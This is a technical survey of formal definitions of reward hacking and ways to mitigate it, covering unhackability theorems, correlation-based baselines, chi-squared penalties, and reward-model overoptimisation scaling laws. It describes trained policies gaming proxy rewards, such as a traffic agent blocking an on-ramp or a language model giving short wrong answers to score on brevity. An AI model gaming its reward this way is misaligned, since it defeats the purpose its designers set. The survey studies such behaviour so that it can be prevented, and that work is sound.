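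For the robot, the best policy cleans everything and the worst cleans nothing. "Attic only" has α = 1/3 and β = 1/2. Cleaning everything with probability 5/12, and nothing otherwise, is worth 1.25 under the true reward and about 0.83 under the proxy. "Attic only" is worth 1 under both, so the two functions rank these policies in opposite orders. An unhackable pair must therefore have α = β for every policy, so both functions rank all policies identically. The argument does not carry over to policies without memory, because a robot that tosses a coin once and then keeps going left or right along a corridor behaves differently from one that tosses a coin at every step.

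Linearity matters because conflict-free simplifications are easy to find among functions in general. Skalse's later summary, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, compares tanh(x) with the function that equals x for positive numbers and 0 otherwise. The two functions never order a pair of numbers in opposite ways, although the second treats all negative numbers as equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later derived Theorem 1 differently, from the directions in which the two returns rise as the policy changes. Unless these directions agree, some small policy change raises one return and lowers the other. The argument also covers a system with the right reward but a wrong model of how its environment behaves.

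The paper's abstract slightly overstates the theorem by saying that, for the set of all randomised policies, two reward functions can be unhackable only "if one of them is constant". This omits equivalent functions. For example, doubling every reward gives a proxy that is neither constant nor hackable. The paper's later summary lists the cases correctly. The same problem applies to the conference version, which appeared at NeurIPS as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*.

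Considering only the policies that training is likely to produce may not avoid conflicts, because the theorem also applies to the set of all policies whose proxy return is within any fixed distance of the best. On the proxy [1, 1, 0], always cleaning just the attic and bedroom has the maximum proxy return of 2. Always cleaning the attic and kitchen, and cleaning the bedroom 95 percent of the time, has a proxy return of 1.95. The true returns are 2 and 2.95, so two policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy have a large conflict. The theorem also covers nearly deterministic policies, which take one action in each state with at least some fixed probability below 1. According to the later summary, it covers the policies close to a given base policy as well. In a small enough neighbourhood of the base policy, conflicts still exist but are small, because all returns there are nearly equal.

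### Finite sets and simplifications

Finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies, do allow non-trivial unhackable pairs. Theorem 2 of Skalse and colleagues states that if at least two policies in the set have different visit counts, every reward function R₁ has a non-trivial, non-equivalent partner that is unhackable with it. One way to find a partner is to gradually turn R₁ into its negative. By the end every strict preference has reversed, so some preference must first become a tie. The reward function at the first tie is the partner, because no preference has reversed yet but at least one distinction has disappeared.

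This needs a small correction. With only two policies, a non-trivial reward function must prefer one or the other, so two such functions either agree completely or conflict. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that the same is true whenever the visit counts lie on a line, and it adds the condition that they do not. It treats the omission as a minor oversight, but the visit counts for the three policies of the robot with the fragile motor do lie on a line. The coin-tossing policy's counts are a mixture of the other two policies' counts, so every reward function ranks it between them or ties all three. No partial proxy is safe for that set, although it is finite.

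Even with the correction, the theorem is of little use to designers. Skalse wrote in a later summary that it is unlikely to help much in practice, because the partner can be a slightly altered copy of the original reward function. A useful proxy would leave out much more of the original. Language models also sample their answers from probabilities that training adjusts gradually, so a short list of fixed policies describes them poorly.

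Skalse and colleagues also define a stricter relation called simplification. R₂ is a simplification of R₁ if it keeps every tie, never reverses a strict preference, and turns at least one strict preference into a tie. For fixed choices of rooms, [1, 1, 1] is a simplification of [1, 1.5, 2]. However, [1, 1, 0] is not a simplification of [1, 1, 1], even though the two are unhackable. Leaving out the kitchen removes some distinctions, but it also ranks the attic above the kitchen, while the true reward ranks them equally.

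Theorem 3 gives a test for whether a non-trivial simplification exists in a finite set. Let D be the number of independent directions in which the policies' visit counts vary. Then group the policies by their return under R₁ and take the differences between the visit counts within each group. Let d be the number of independent directions among these differences. A non-trivial simplification exists if and only if

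d ≤ D − 2.

Keeping the ties uses up d of the D dimensions. One of the remaining dimensions only rescales R₁, so changing the ranking requires at least one more. If the robot goes through the rooms in turn and decides in each whether to clean, D = 3. Under [1, 1, 1], the ties between cleaning different single rooms give d = 2, so there is no non-trivial simplification. Under [1, 1.5, 2], there are no ties, so d = 0, and [1, 1, 1] is a simplification.

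Skalse and colleagues count the independent vectors among the visit counts themselves, which gives one more than D as defined here. Their version therefore implies that two policies with different returns allow a non-trivial simplification. This is false, because the only possible new tie makes the proxy trivial. Counting directions of variation, as D does, removes the error.

### How well the definition fits

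The definition does very well as a basis for theorems, since a single pair of inequalities leads to a result that holds in every environment with finitely many states and actions. It does less well at separating clear cases of reward hacking from clear non-cases, partly because it applies to pairs of reward functions rather than to what a system does. The score in the boat race and the aim of finishing quickly would be a hackable pair even if the agent had never found the lagoon. Skalse and colleagues accept that a hackable pair is far from guaranteeing that hacking will occur.

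It is also symmetric, so exchanging the proxy and the true reward makes no difference. Skalse and colleagues regard this as the main problem with its strictness. A policy with a low proxy return and a high true return matters much less than one with a high proxy return and a low true return, because an agent is very unlikely to find the first kind by accident, as with a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues do warn that simple behaviours with a low proxy return and a high true return might appear early in training and lead developers to trust the proxy, and that further training could then eliminate those behaviours.

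Restricting attention to sequences of policies along which the proxy return rises does not narrow the definition, because the two policies in any reversal already form such a sequence. The definition ignores which policies training actually reaches. Suppose a robot starts by cleaning each room half the time and trains on [1, 1, 0]. It learns to clean the attic and bedroom every time, but the proxy gives it no reason to change how often it cleans the kitchen. If that stays at one half, the true return rises from 1.5 to 2.5, even though the pair is hackable.

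The definition treats tiny reversals the same as large ones, so the proxies [1, 1, 1.001] and [1, 0, 0] are both hackable. With the first, a change that raises the proxy return can never lower the true return by as much as 0.001. With the second, giving up the bedroom and kitchen for a 1 percent chance of cleaning the attic raises the proxy return and lowers the true return by 1.99.

Skalse and colleagues propose several relaxations for future work. A relaxed definition could ignore a reversal unless the two policies differ in true return by more than some ε, count how many policies the proxy puts in the wrong order, or weight conflicts by the probability that they would come up in training. The probabilistic versions seem closest to what people care about, but they need a model of training, which the original definition was meant to avoid.

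The version with ε allows a simple guarantee. If the two reward functions differ by at most c for every state and action, their returns differ by at most c/(1 − γ). A change that raises the proxy return therefore lowers the true return by less than 2c/(1 − γ). With c = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this is 0.2, compared with a maximum return of 10 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The guarantee requires the bound c to hold everywhere, even on unusual inputs. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies a similar relaxation to errors in a model of the environment and calculates how far ahead a system can plan before a reversal larger than ε becomes possible.

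Another way to break the symmetry is to look only at the policies that score highest on the proxy. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, do this for language models trained on a combination of rewards. They count hacking only if, for every policy that is optimal on the combined proxy, some other policy has a strictly lower proxy return and a strictly higher true return. Suppose a careful answer to a mathematics problem is right 90 percent of the time but never short, and a bare guess is always short but never right. If the proxy gives one point for correctness and one for brevity, the guess scores 1 and the careful answer averages 0.9. If the true reward is correctness alone, training on the sum leads to hacking. In one of their examples, a model trained on such a sum gave a wrong answer in 8 tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), while the same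 model trained on correctness alone gave a right answer in 205.

This definition gives different results for the cleaning robot. Neither [1, 1, 0] nor [1, 0, 0] counts as hacking, because cleaning all three rooms is optimal under both proxies and the true reward. A robot trained on [1, 0, 0] might still clean only the attic, which is equally optimal under that proxy. Li and colleagues' condition removes the symmetry but still counts trivial losses. If the proxy has a single optimal policy, the condition holds exactly when that policy falls short of the true optimum, by however little.

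These limits also affect what one can conclude from Theorem 1. Skalse and colleagues argue that a reward function for a narrow task, seen as a proxy for broad human values, will invariably be hackable. They say that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized", and recommend validating any policy trained on one before deploying it. The recommendation is sound, but hackability alone does not establish that optimization is unsafe. The theorem shows that a reversal exists somewhere among the policies, not that training will find it or that it will do serious harm. Skalse and colleagues themselves caution against drawing strong conclusions.

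### A guarantee from two policies

The definition is still a standard reference. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call it "canonical" but "particularly strict". They nevertheless prove, by choosing a very small set of policies, that their method produces an unhackable pair.

The method learns a correction to add to a designer's proxy reward. In each round, a policy trains on the current reward. A judge then compares its runs with those of a reference policy, which might come from a few human demonstrations or an existing system. The method adjusts the correction to fit these judgements, mainly by lowering rewards that were too high.

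Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that if the policy is optimal for the repaired reward and does not change from one round to the next, its true return is at least as high as the reference policy's. Under the repaired reward, every run of the optimal policy is at least as good as every run of the reference policy. The repaired reward agrees with all the recorded judgements, and those judgements reflect the true reward, so the same holds under the true reward. Neither reward ranks the reference policy strictly higher, so the two rewards are unhackable relative to these two policies.

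The proof assumes that the judge never makes a mistake, compares every run of one policy with every run of the other, and rates a run by how much its actions lose compared with optimal ones. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call the last assumption strong for whole runs. In their experiments, simulated judges instead compared total rewards, with some noise, so the theorem's conditions did not strictly hold. The method still produced policies better than the reference in all four environments (traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a small grid world).

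But the strength of the guarantee depends mostly on which policies it covers. Even the poor proxy [1, 0, 0] is unhackable if the only policies are "attic only" and "clean nothing", but adding "bedroom and kitchen" brings the conflict back. Further training can also add policies. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on the repaired rewards for longer than they had during the repair, the results held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulators, but true performance eventually deteriorated in the insulin simulator.

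With only two policies, the guarantee means that the trained policy is no worse than the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues consider unhackability too strict to describe real proxies, and they base their rival definition on that comparison.

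## Reward hacking as doing worse than a baseline

Laidlaw and colleagues want their definition to exclude functions that were never reasonable proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. They also want it to specify how bad the results must be to count as reward hacking. A chatbot that produces nonsense after training has clearly hacked its reward model, but one that produces mediocre answers may not have. In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a short talk on the paper, Laidlaw (2025) acknowledges that people tend to recognise reward hacking when they see it, but suggests that the lack of a formal definition has held back better remedies.

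### Correlation under a base policy

A single base policy meets both requirements. It represents the behaviour designers had in mind when they wrote the reward function, or the behaviour that produced the data they learned it from. In traffic control, for example, average speed is a sensible proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally.

Let R_T be the true reward and R_P the proxy. Sample pairs of state and action in proportion to the base policy's occupancy measure, and let m_T, m_P, σ_T and σ_P be the means and standard deviations of the two rewards over this sample. By Definition 4.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues, the proxy is r-correlated if

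E[(R_P − m_P)(R_T − m_T)] / (σ_P σ_T) = r, with r > 0.

Here r is the ordinary correlation coefficient. The sign-reversed reward has r = −1, so it does not count as a proxy. The condition does not limit the proxy's errors in situations the base policy never reaches.

A learned reward function qualifies if it is accurate enough on the base policy's behaviour. If its mean squared error there is at most a fraction ε of the variance of the true reward, then its correlation r with the true reward is at least 1 − ε. For example, an error of at most 10 percent of the variance ensures a correlation of at least 0.9.

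Under Definition 4.2, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for a correlated proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if this happens for at least one policy with the highest possible proxy return.

The three-room cleaning robot shows how far the baseline definition departs from unhackability. Suppose the base policy cleans each room half the time, independently of the others, for a true return of 1.5. The proxy [1, 1, 0], which leaves out the kitchen, has a correlation of about 0.82 with the true reward [1, 1, 1]. Every policy that maximises this proxy cleans the attic and the bedroom, so its true return is at least 2 and the proxy is not hackable under the baseline definition. The same proxy is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition if the robot can choose at random. The proxy [1, 0, 0] is hackable under both definitions. Its correlation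 with the true reward is about 0.58, but cleaning only the attic maximises it and gives a true return of 1, which is below the base policy's 1.5.

### A rare outcome that the proxy overrates

A high correlation does not prevent a disaster. Suppose a policy makes a single choice among three outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability under the base policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.4995 | 0 | 0 |
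| b | 0.4995 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0.001 | −10 | 5 |

The two rewards agree on 99.9 percent of what the base policy does. The true reward has a mean of 0.4895 and a standard deviation of about 0.600, while the proxy has a mean of 0.5045 and a standard deviation of about 0.520. Their covariance is about 0.203, so their correlation is 0.203/(0.600 × 0.520), or about 0.65. Always choosing c maximises the proxy but earns a true reward of −10, compared with 0.49 for the base policy, even though most people would call a proxy with this correlation decent.

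The proxy was informative about the choice between a and b, which is nearly all the base policy faced. Optimisation moved the policy to the one outcome where the proxy and the true reward disagreed. Laidlaw and colleagues see the same pattern in the traffic simulator, where the policy trained on average speed stops a car on the on-ramp indefinitely. Traffic on the motorway flows freely, but the cars behind the stopped one never arrive. Hardly any human driver would do this.

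### A lower bound on the true gain

This diagnosis suggests a remedy: optimise the proxy, but penalise the policy for going where the base policy rarely goes. Theorem 5.1 makes it precise. Let G_T and G_P be the amounts by which policy π improves on the base policy in true and proxy return. If π never visits a pair of state and action that the base policy never visits, then

G_T/σ_T ≥ (1/r) × [G_P/σ_P − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

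The left-hand side is the gain that people care about, measured in standard deviations of the true reward. The first term in the brackets is the proxy gain on the same kind of scale. The second is a penalty that depends on how weak the correlation is and on how far the policy's behaviour has shifted. The shift is the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = Σ μ(s, a)²/μ₀(s, a) − 1,

where μ and μ₀ are the occupancy measures of π and the base policy. It is 0 if the two are identical, and it grows very large if π often does something that the base policy rarely does. In the example, where the occupancy measure is just the probability of each outcome, always choosing b gives 1/0.4995 − 1, or about 1, and always choosing c gives 1/0.001 − 1 = 999.

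The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, then subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the average of any function by at most √χ² times that function's standard deviation under the base policy. The proxy gain can therefore exceed r times the true gain by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem.

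Always choosing b raises the proxy by 0.4955, or 0.954 standard deviations, and the penalty is 0.761. Dividing the difference, 0.193, by r and multiplying by σ_T gives a guaranteed gain of about 0.18, while the real gain is 0.51. Always choosing c raises the proxy by 8.65 standard deviations, but the penalty is 24, so the bound allows a loss of up to 14.2. The real loss is 10.5.

Since designers cannot see the true reward, Laidlaw and colleagues propose maximising the part of the bound that they can compute, which is the proxy return minus λ√χ², with λ = σ_P√(1 − r²). The base policy incurs no penalty, so the best policy by this measure has a lower bound of at least zero and cannot do worse than the base policy. In the example, the best policy chooses b about 98.7 percent of the time and c, the disastrous outcome, about 1.3 percent. It chooses c 13 times as often as before because its proxy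 reward is so high, but the true return still rises from 0.49 to 0.86.

The theorem guards against losses but does not guarantee gains. For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments in which some policy beats the base policy on both rewards but the bound is never positive. They also construct others in which maximising the bound produces the best possible policy. The bound cannot certify a gain in true reward of more than (1 − √(1 − r²))/r times √χ² standard deviations. For χ² = 1, this ceiling is 0.05 at a correlation of 0.1, 0.37 at 0.65 and 0.63 at 0.9. The ceiling rises as the proxy improves, so the paper's main text is wrong to state that the bound decreases as a function of r.

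### Penalising visits or penalising actions

RLHF usually penalizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend replacing both the KL divergence and the action probabilities it compares.

KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, whereas chi-squared grows with the ratio itself. Always choosing c makes that outcome 1,000 times as likely as before, which gives a KL divergence of only 6.9 but a chi-squared divergence of 999. A KL penalty mild enough to allow useful changes may therefore also allow extreme ones.

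Comparing action probabilities can also miss large changes in what happens. Suppose an agent usually starts in a good state and at each step has a 1 percent chance of choosing to move to a bad state it cannot leave. A second policy makes that choice 2 percent of the time. The two policies' action probabilities are almost the same at every step, but with a discount factor of 0.99, the good state's share of the discounted time falls from a half to a third. If the proxy swaps the values of these two states but is right about enough others, it still correlates with the true reward, and the second policy scores higher on the proxy while incurring only a small penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues use this construction to prove that penalties on action probabilities cannot in general guarantee an improvement. Their proof covers a broad family of divergences, including KL and chi-squared, however they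 are scaled.

The distinction disappears for a chatbot that is scored once for each complete answer, because the base policy and the trained policy receive the same prompts. Laidlaw and colleagues expect it to matter once developers train language models over long conversations or with tools, where a model's early actions affect its later inputs.

### Five experiments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition and the remedy in five environments, each with its own base policy:

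- In traffic control, the base policy imitates a standard model of human driving.
- In pandemic policy, an agent sets the level of lockdown and the proxy omits the political cost. The base policy imitates hand-written strategies and ones that governments really used.
- In insulin dosing, the true reward measures a patient's health risk and the proxy emphasises the cost of insulin. The base policy imitates a conventional automatic controller.
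- In the chatbot experiment, a reward model with 70 million parameters serves as the proxy and one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward. The base policy is a small language model before reinforcement learning.
- In a toy gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered.

In every environment, the proxy correlated with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and optimising the proxy alone reduced the true return to below the baseline. The researchers then trained policies with KL and chi-squared penalties on actions, states and state-action pairs, using a range of penalty strengths and five random seeds per setting. The table gives each method's median true return at its best penalty strength.

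| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | KL on actions | Chi-squared on state–action visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
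| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The recommended chi-squared penalty beat the baseline in every environment, while a KL penalty on actions achieved almost no improvement in the pandemic and insulin simulators. The best penalised result for the pandemic, however, was −10.24, from a KL penalty on states. Training on the true reward achieved −2.65, so staying close to the base policy can mean giving up most of the possible improvement.

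The chatbot result is harder to interpret because its "true" reward is another learned model. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy could hack this model too, so they did not train on it directly. As a further check, they used a separate language model to compare answers from the trained and base policies. With the chi-squared penalty, the trained policy won between 52 and 54 percent of comparisons, depending on the seed. With the KL penalty, it won between 12 and 54 percent, because one of the five runs had hacked the proxy.

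These figures support the method more than the theorem. Choosing the best penalty strength required the true reward, which the method is supposed to do without, and the results depended heavily on that choice. In traffic control, a state–action chi-squared penalty of 0.00004 produced the −1.15 in the table. Half that strength gave a similar median but enormous variation between seeds, and a quarter of it gave −54.35, about as bad as no penalty. By Laidlaw and colleagues' estimate of σ_P, the best strength was a fifth of σ_P for traffic and a fiftieth for the pandemic. The formula for λ would recommend those strengths at correlations of 0.98 and 0.9998, respectively. Unless the proxies were that good, the penalties that gave the best results were too weak for the theorem to cover.

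### The worst true reward that fits

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep the definition but consider the guarantee too weak. They suppose that the true reward could be any function with correlation r to the proxy and a given mean and standard deviation under the base policy. They then calculate the smallest true gain that a policy could have. Writing g for G_P/σ_P, the result is

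G_T/σ_T ≥ r g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

This is the exact worst case, so the earlier bound is never stronger. The improvement comes from subtracting g² inside the root, because part of the shift in behaviour is towards outcomes with high proxy reward, and the correlation already determines that part's average effect on the true reward. In the three-outcome example, the guaranteed gain from always choosing b rises from 0.18 to 0.23.

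Only two possible true rewards fit this example. The original gives a, b and c values of 0, 1 and −10, and the other gives them values of about 0.22, 0.72 and 17.7. Both have the same mean, the same standard deviation and the same correlation of 0.65 with the proxy, but c is by far the worst option under the first and by far the best under the second. Always choosing b gains 0.51 under the first and 0.23 under the second, so 0.23 is the most that anyone could guarantee. A correlation coefficient limits how much the proxy and the true reward differ on average, but it doesn't determine where they differ.

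Liu and colleagues train policies to maximise this worst case and rerun all five environments. They criticise the original experiments for tuning the penalty against the true reward, which they call "infeasible in practice", and for how the method measures χ². No formula gives the divergence between two occupancy measures in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, called a discriminator, to tell the trained policy's visits from the base policy's. Its output estimates the ratio between the two. Liu and colleagues found that the original method updated the discriminator too few times, so some policies still reached pairs of state and action that the base policy never visits, where the theorem does not apply. Training the discriminator more thoroughly made such visits rarer but lowered the true return in the traffic simulator and the gridworld.

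Their own method did much better on worst-case return, the quantity it optimises, but its results on the true reward that the simulators compute were mixed. In traffic control, the base policy scored −1,004 in their runs, the original method −666 and theirs −750. In the pandemic simulator, the base policy scored −12.01, the original method −12.84 and theirs −11.01. The original method's score in the pandemic simulator, where Laidlaw and colleagues had reported an improvement over the base policy, was low enough to count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

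Liu and colleagues also have to choose a value for r, and they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. They pick the value with the best worst-case return and suggest starting from a moderate one. In traffic control, they tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, and only 0.3 and 0.4 produced policies that beat the base policy on the true reward.

### Verdicts that depend on the baseline

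The base policy determines both whether a function counts as a proxy and how well a policy must do, so changing it can reverse the verdict in two ways. The first is by changing the threshold. The proxy [1, 1, 0] was not hackable when the base policy cleaned each room half the time. But if the base policy cleans each room more than two thirds of the time, it earns more than 2, which is more than the trained robot earns by cleaning only the attic and the bedroom. The same proxy and the same trained robot are then a case of reward hacking.

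The correlation also depends on the base policy. In the three-outcome example, suppose the base policy chooses c slightly more often and splits the rest equally between a and b. The correlation turns negative once the probability of c exceeds about 0.53 percent. The proxy still leads a policy to choose c every time, and the result is still −10, but this no longer counts as reward hacking under the definition because the proxy was not a reasonable one. If the base policy never chooses c, the correlation is 1.

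Laidlaw and colleagues could reply that this dependence is intended, since a proxy is reasonable only relative to some range of behaviour. The reply works well for RLHF, where the model before reinforcement learning is an obvious baseline, but less well for a system that learns from scratch. In the gridworld, the researchers made a base policy by training on the true reward and then adding a 10 percent chance of a random action. This method works only where someone can already write down the true reward.

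The threshold also excludes loopholes that leave people better off. If the true value of c were 0.6 instead of −10, training on the proxy would still lead to always choosing c, because the proxy overrates it at 5, even though b is worth 1. But 0.6 is above the baseline of 0.50, so the definition would not count this as hacking. This follows from the decision not to count merely mediocre results. The definition therefore fits an everyday sense of harm better than the idea of a system exploiting a flaw in its reward. Someone who wants to find such flaws before they become dangerous would want to know about this one.

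Poor training causes the opposite problem. A proxy identical to the true reward has a correlation of 1, but a policy that has just begun to learn from it may do worse than the base policy. Definition 4.2, read literally, counts this as reward hacking if the policy was "optimized" for the proxy, but it does not say how much optimisation that takes. The problem also arises with fully trained policies. At the strongest chi-squared penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues tried for insulin dosing, λ = σ_P, the theorem rules out hacking for any positive correlation. But the median true return was −113.3 thousand, well below the baseline of −72.6 thousand. An exact optimiser could not have produced this result, so the loss must come from imperfect training or from errors in estimating the divergence. The definition of a hackable proxy avoids the problem by considering only optimal policies, but nobody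 can compute those for a language model.

Finally, applying the definition requires r, which depends on the true reward. Liu and colleagues suggest obtaining the true reward for a sample of the base policy's behaviour, estimating the correlation from it and using the lower end of a confidence interval. This is sensible if people can score individual actions reliably, but it can still fail when the dangerous outcome is rare. A sample of 100 choices from the three-outcome base policy has a 90 percent chance of containing no c. The true and proxy rewards then agree on every choice in the sample, so the estimated correlation is exactly 1 and the recommended penalty is zero. Training on the proxy without a penalty leads to c. Even a sample of 1,000 misses c more than a third of the time. Rare but extreme errors like this one are called heavy-tailed, and they are central to accounts of reward hacking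 under increasing optimisation.

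## Reward hacking as over-optimisation, tampering or neglect

Many researchers define reward hacking as over-optimisation, where pushing the proxy reward past some point makes the true reward fall. Others define it by its cause. The reward signal may be corrupt, perhaps because the agent interfered with it, or the proxy may omit something that the agent then neglects.

### The rise and fall of the true reward

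Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised against each proxy using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

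Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. With the original policy's average gold score set to 0, these formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α measures how fast the gold score rises at first, and β measures how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, so with α = 1 and β = 0.2 the curve peaks when n is about 1,400 answers. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

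Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, but settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more data gave higher peaks and gentler declines. A larger policy started from a better score but peaked at about the same distance. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

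Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the decline. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then selecting for a high proxy score selects partly for noise. But each extra unit of proxy reward still brings an expected Var(true)/(Var(true) + Var(noise)) units of true reward. With equal variances, that is half a unit, so the expected true reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

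*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. GPT-4's verdicts on the answers served as the true reward. However, a quadratic function of d, the form of Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, fitted about as well, so these results do not favour either formula.

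Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their model, each possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers and allows a KL divergence of at most K. If a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the expected gain over the base policy is at most

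σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of k draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 log k) above the mean. The KL limit has the same form because a KL budget of K lets the policy choose the best of roughly e^K answers. With p = 1, increasing M from 30,000 to 300,000 raises the data limit by only 10 percent.

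Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0 percent for a curve in log M and 57 percent for a straight line in M.

The bound explains why the true reward stops rising, but not why it falls. The proxy in the proof is the expected true reward given the data, so any policy that scores higher on it also has a higher expected true reward. The true reward falls only if the proxy has systematic errors, such as overrating length.

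### A geometric reason for the turn

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* explains the turn even for simple, hand-written rewards. The visit counts of all policies form a solid with flat faces, like the cube of cleaning probabilities for the three-room robot. Training traces a path through this solid.

Suppose a robot cleans the attic and the kitchen, each with some probability. Cleaning the attic is worth 2, but cleaning the kitchen damages a newly varnished floor and is worth −1. The proxy gives 2 for the attic and 1 for the kitchen. Both probabilities start at one half, and training always changes them in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest, so the attic's probability rises twice as fast as the kitchen's.

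| Stage of training | Attic | Kitchen | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Attic reaches its limit | 100% | 75% | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| End | 100% | 100% | 3 | 1 |

The two reward functions' directions are 53 degrees apart. As long as the angle is below 90 degrees, moving straight along the proxy's direction raises both returns. But once the attic's probability reaches 100 percent, the robot can raise the proxy return only by cleaning the kitchen more often, which lowers the true return. More generally, the path bends each time it reaches a new face of the solid, and it may bend away from the true reward. As the path continues, it turns further from the proxy's direction, so the proxy return rises less and less steeply and the true return is more likely to fall late in training.

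The robot in the example ends with a true return of 1, which is below its peak but above the 0.5 it started with. It has over-optimised the proxy, but it has not hacked the reward under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, with the starting policy as the base policy.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* measures over-optimisation as the drop from the highest true return during training to the final true return, on a scale where the worst possible policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. The robot's drop is 0.25/3, or about 0.08. The true return dropped in 19.3 percent of 30,400 experiments on small artificial environments. The proxies were blends of the true reward with a second, randomly chosen reward, so this percentage depends on how the researchers sampled them. The experiments show that over-optimisation can occur without an unusual flaw in the proxy, but they don't measure how often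 it happens in practice.

The same geometry gives a rule for stopping training in time. If the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, training should stop when the proxy return, per unit of distance travelled, rises at less than sin θ times its unobstructed rate. In the example, sin θ is 0.8. After the attic's probability reaches its limit, the proxy return rises at 45 percent of the unobstructed rate, so training stops exactly at the peak.

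The rule is cautious because it protects against every true reward within the angle. If cleaning the kitchen had really been worth 1, stopping there would have given up 0.25 of a possible 3. In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop but gave up an average of between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. It also requires an upper bound on θ, which the designer must find without knowing the true reward.

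### Heavy-tailed errors

Stopping early and penalising KL divergence both assume that a policy close to the original cannot do much harm. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows when this fails to protect the true reward. It defines the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

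The proof takes a high cut-off t and raises the probability of exceeding it to c/t, for a constant c. This adds at least about c to the average, however high the cut-off. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which the probability rose. The table compares two distributions for c = 10. The probability of exceeding x is x^(−3) in the heavy-tailed distribution and e^(−x) in the light-tailed one.

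| Cut-off t | New probability of exceeding t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

Raising the cut-off from a thousand to a million almost eliminates the penalty for the gain under the heavy tail but has no effect under the light tail. Laidlaw and colleagues' chi-squared penalty avoids this problem if the proxy's variance is finite.

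If the true reward is light-tailed, such a small KL divergence can barely change its average. The policy can therefore have a very high proxy reward and a true reward no better than the base policy's, which Kwa and colleagues call "catastrophic Goodhart". A definition that requires the true reward to fall below the base policy's would not count this as hacking, even though optimisation has not improved the true reward.

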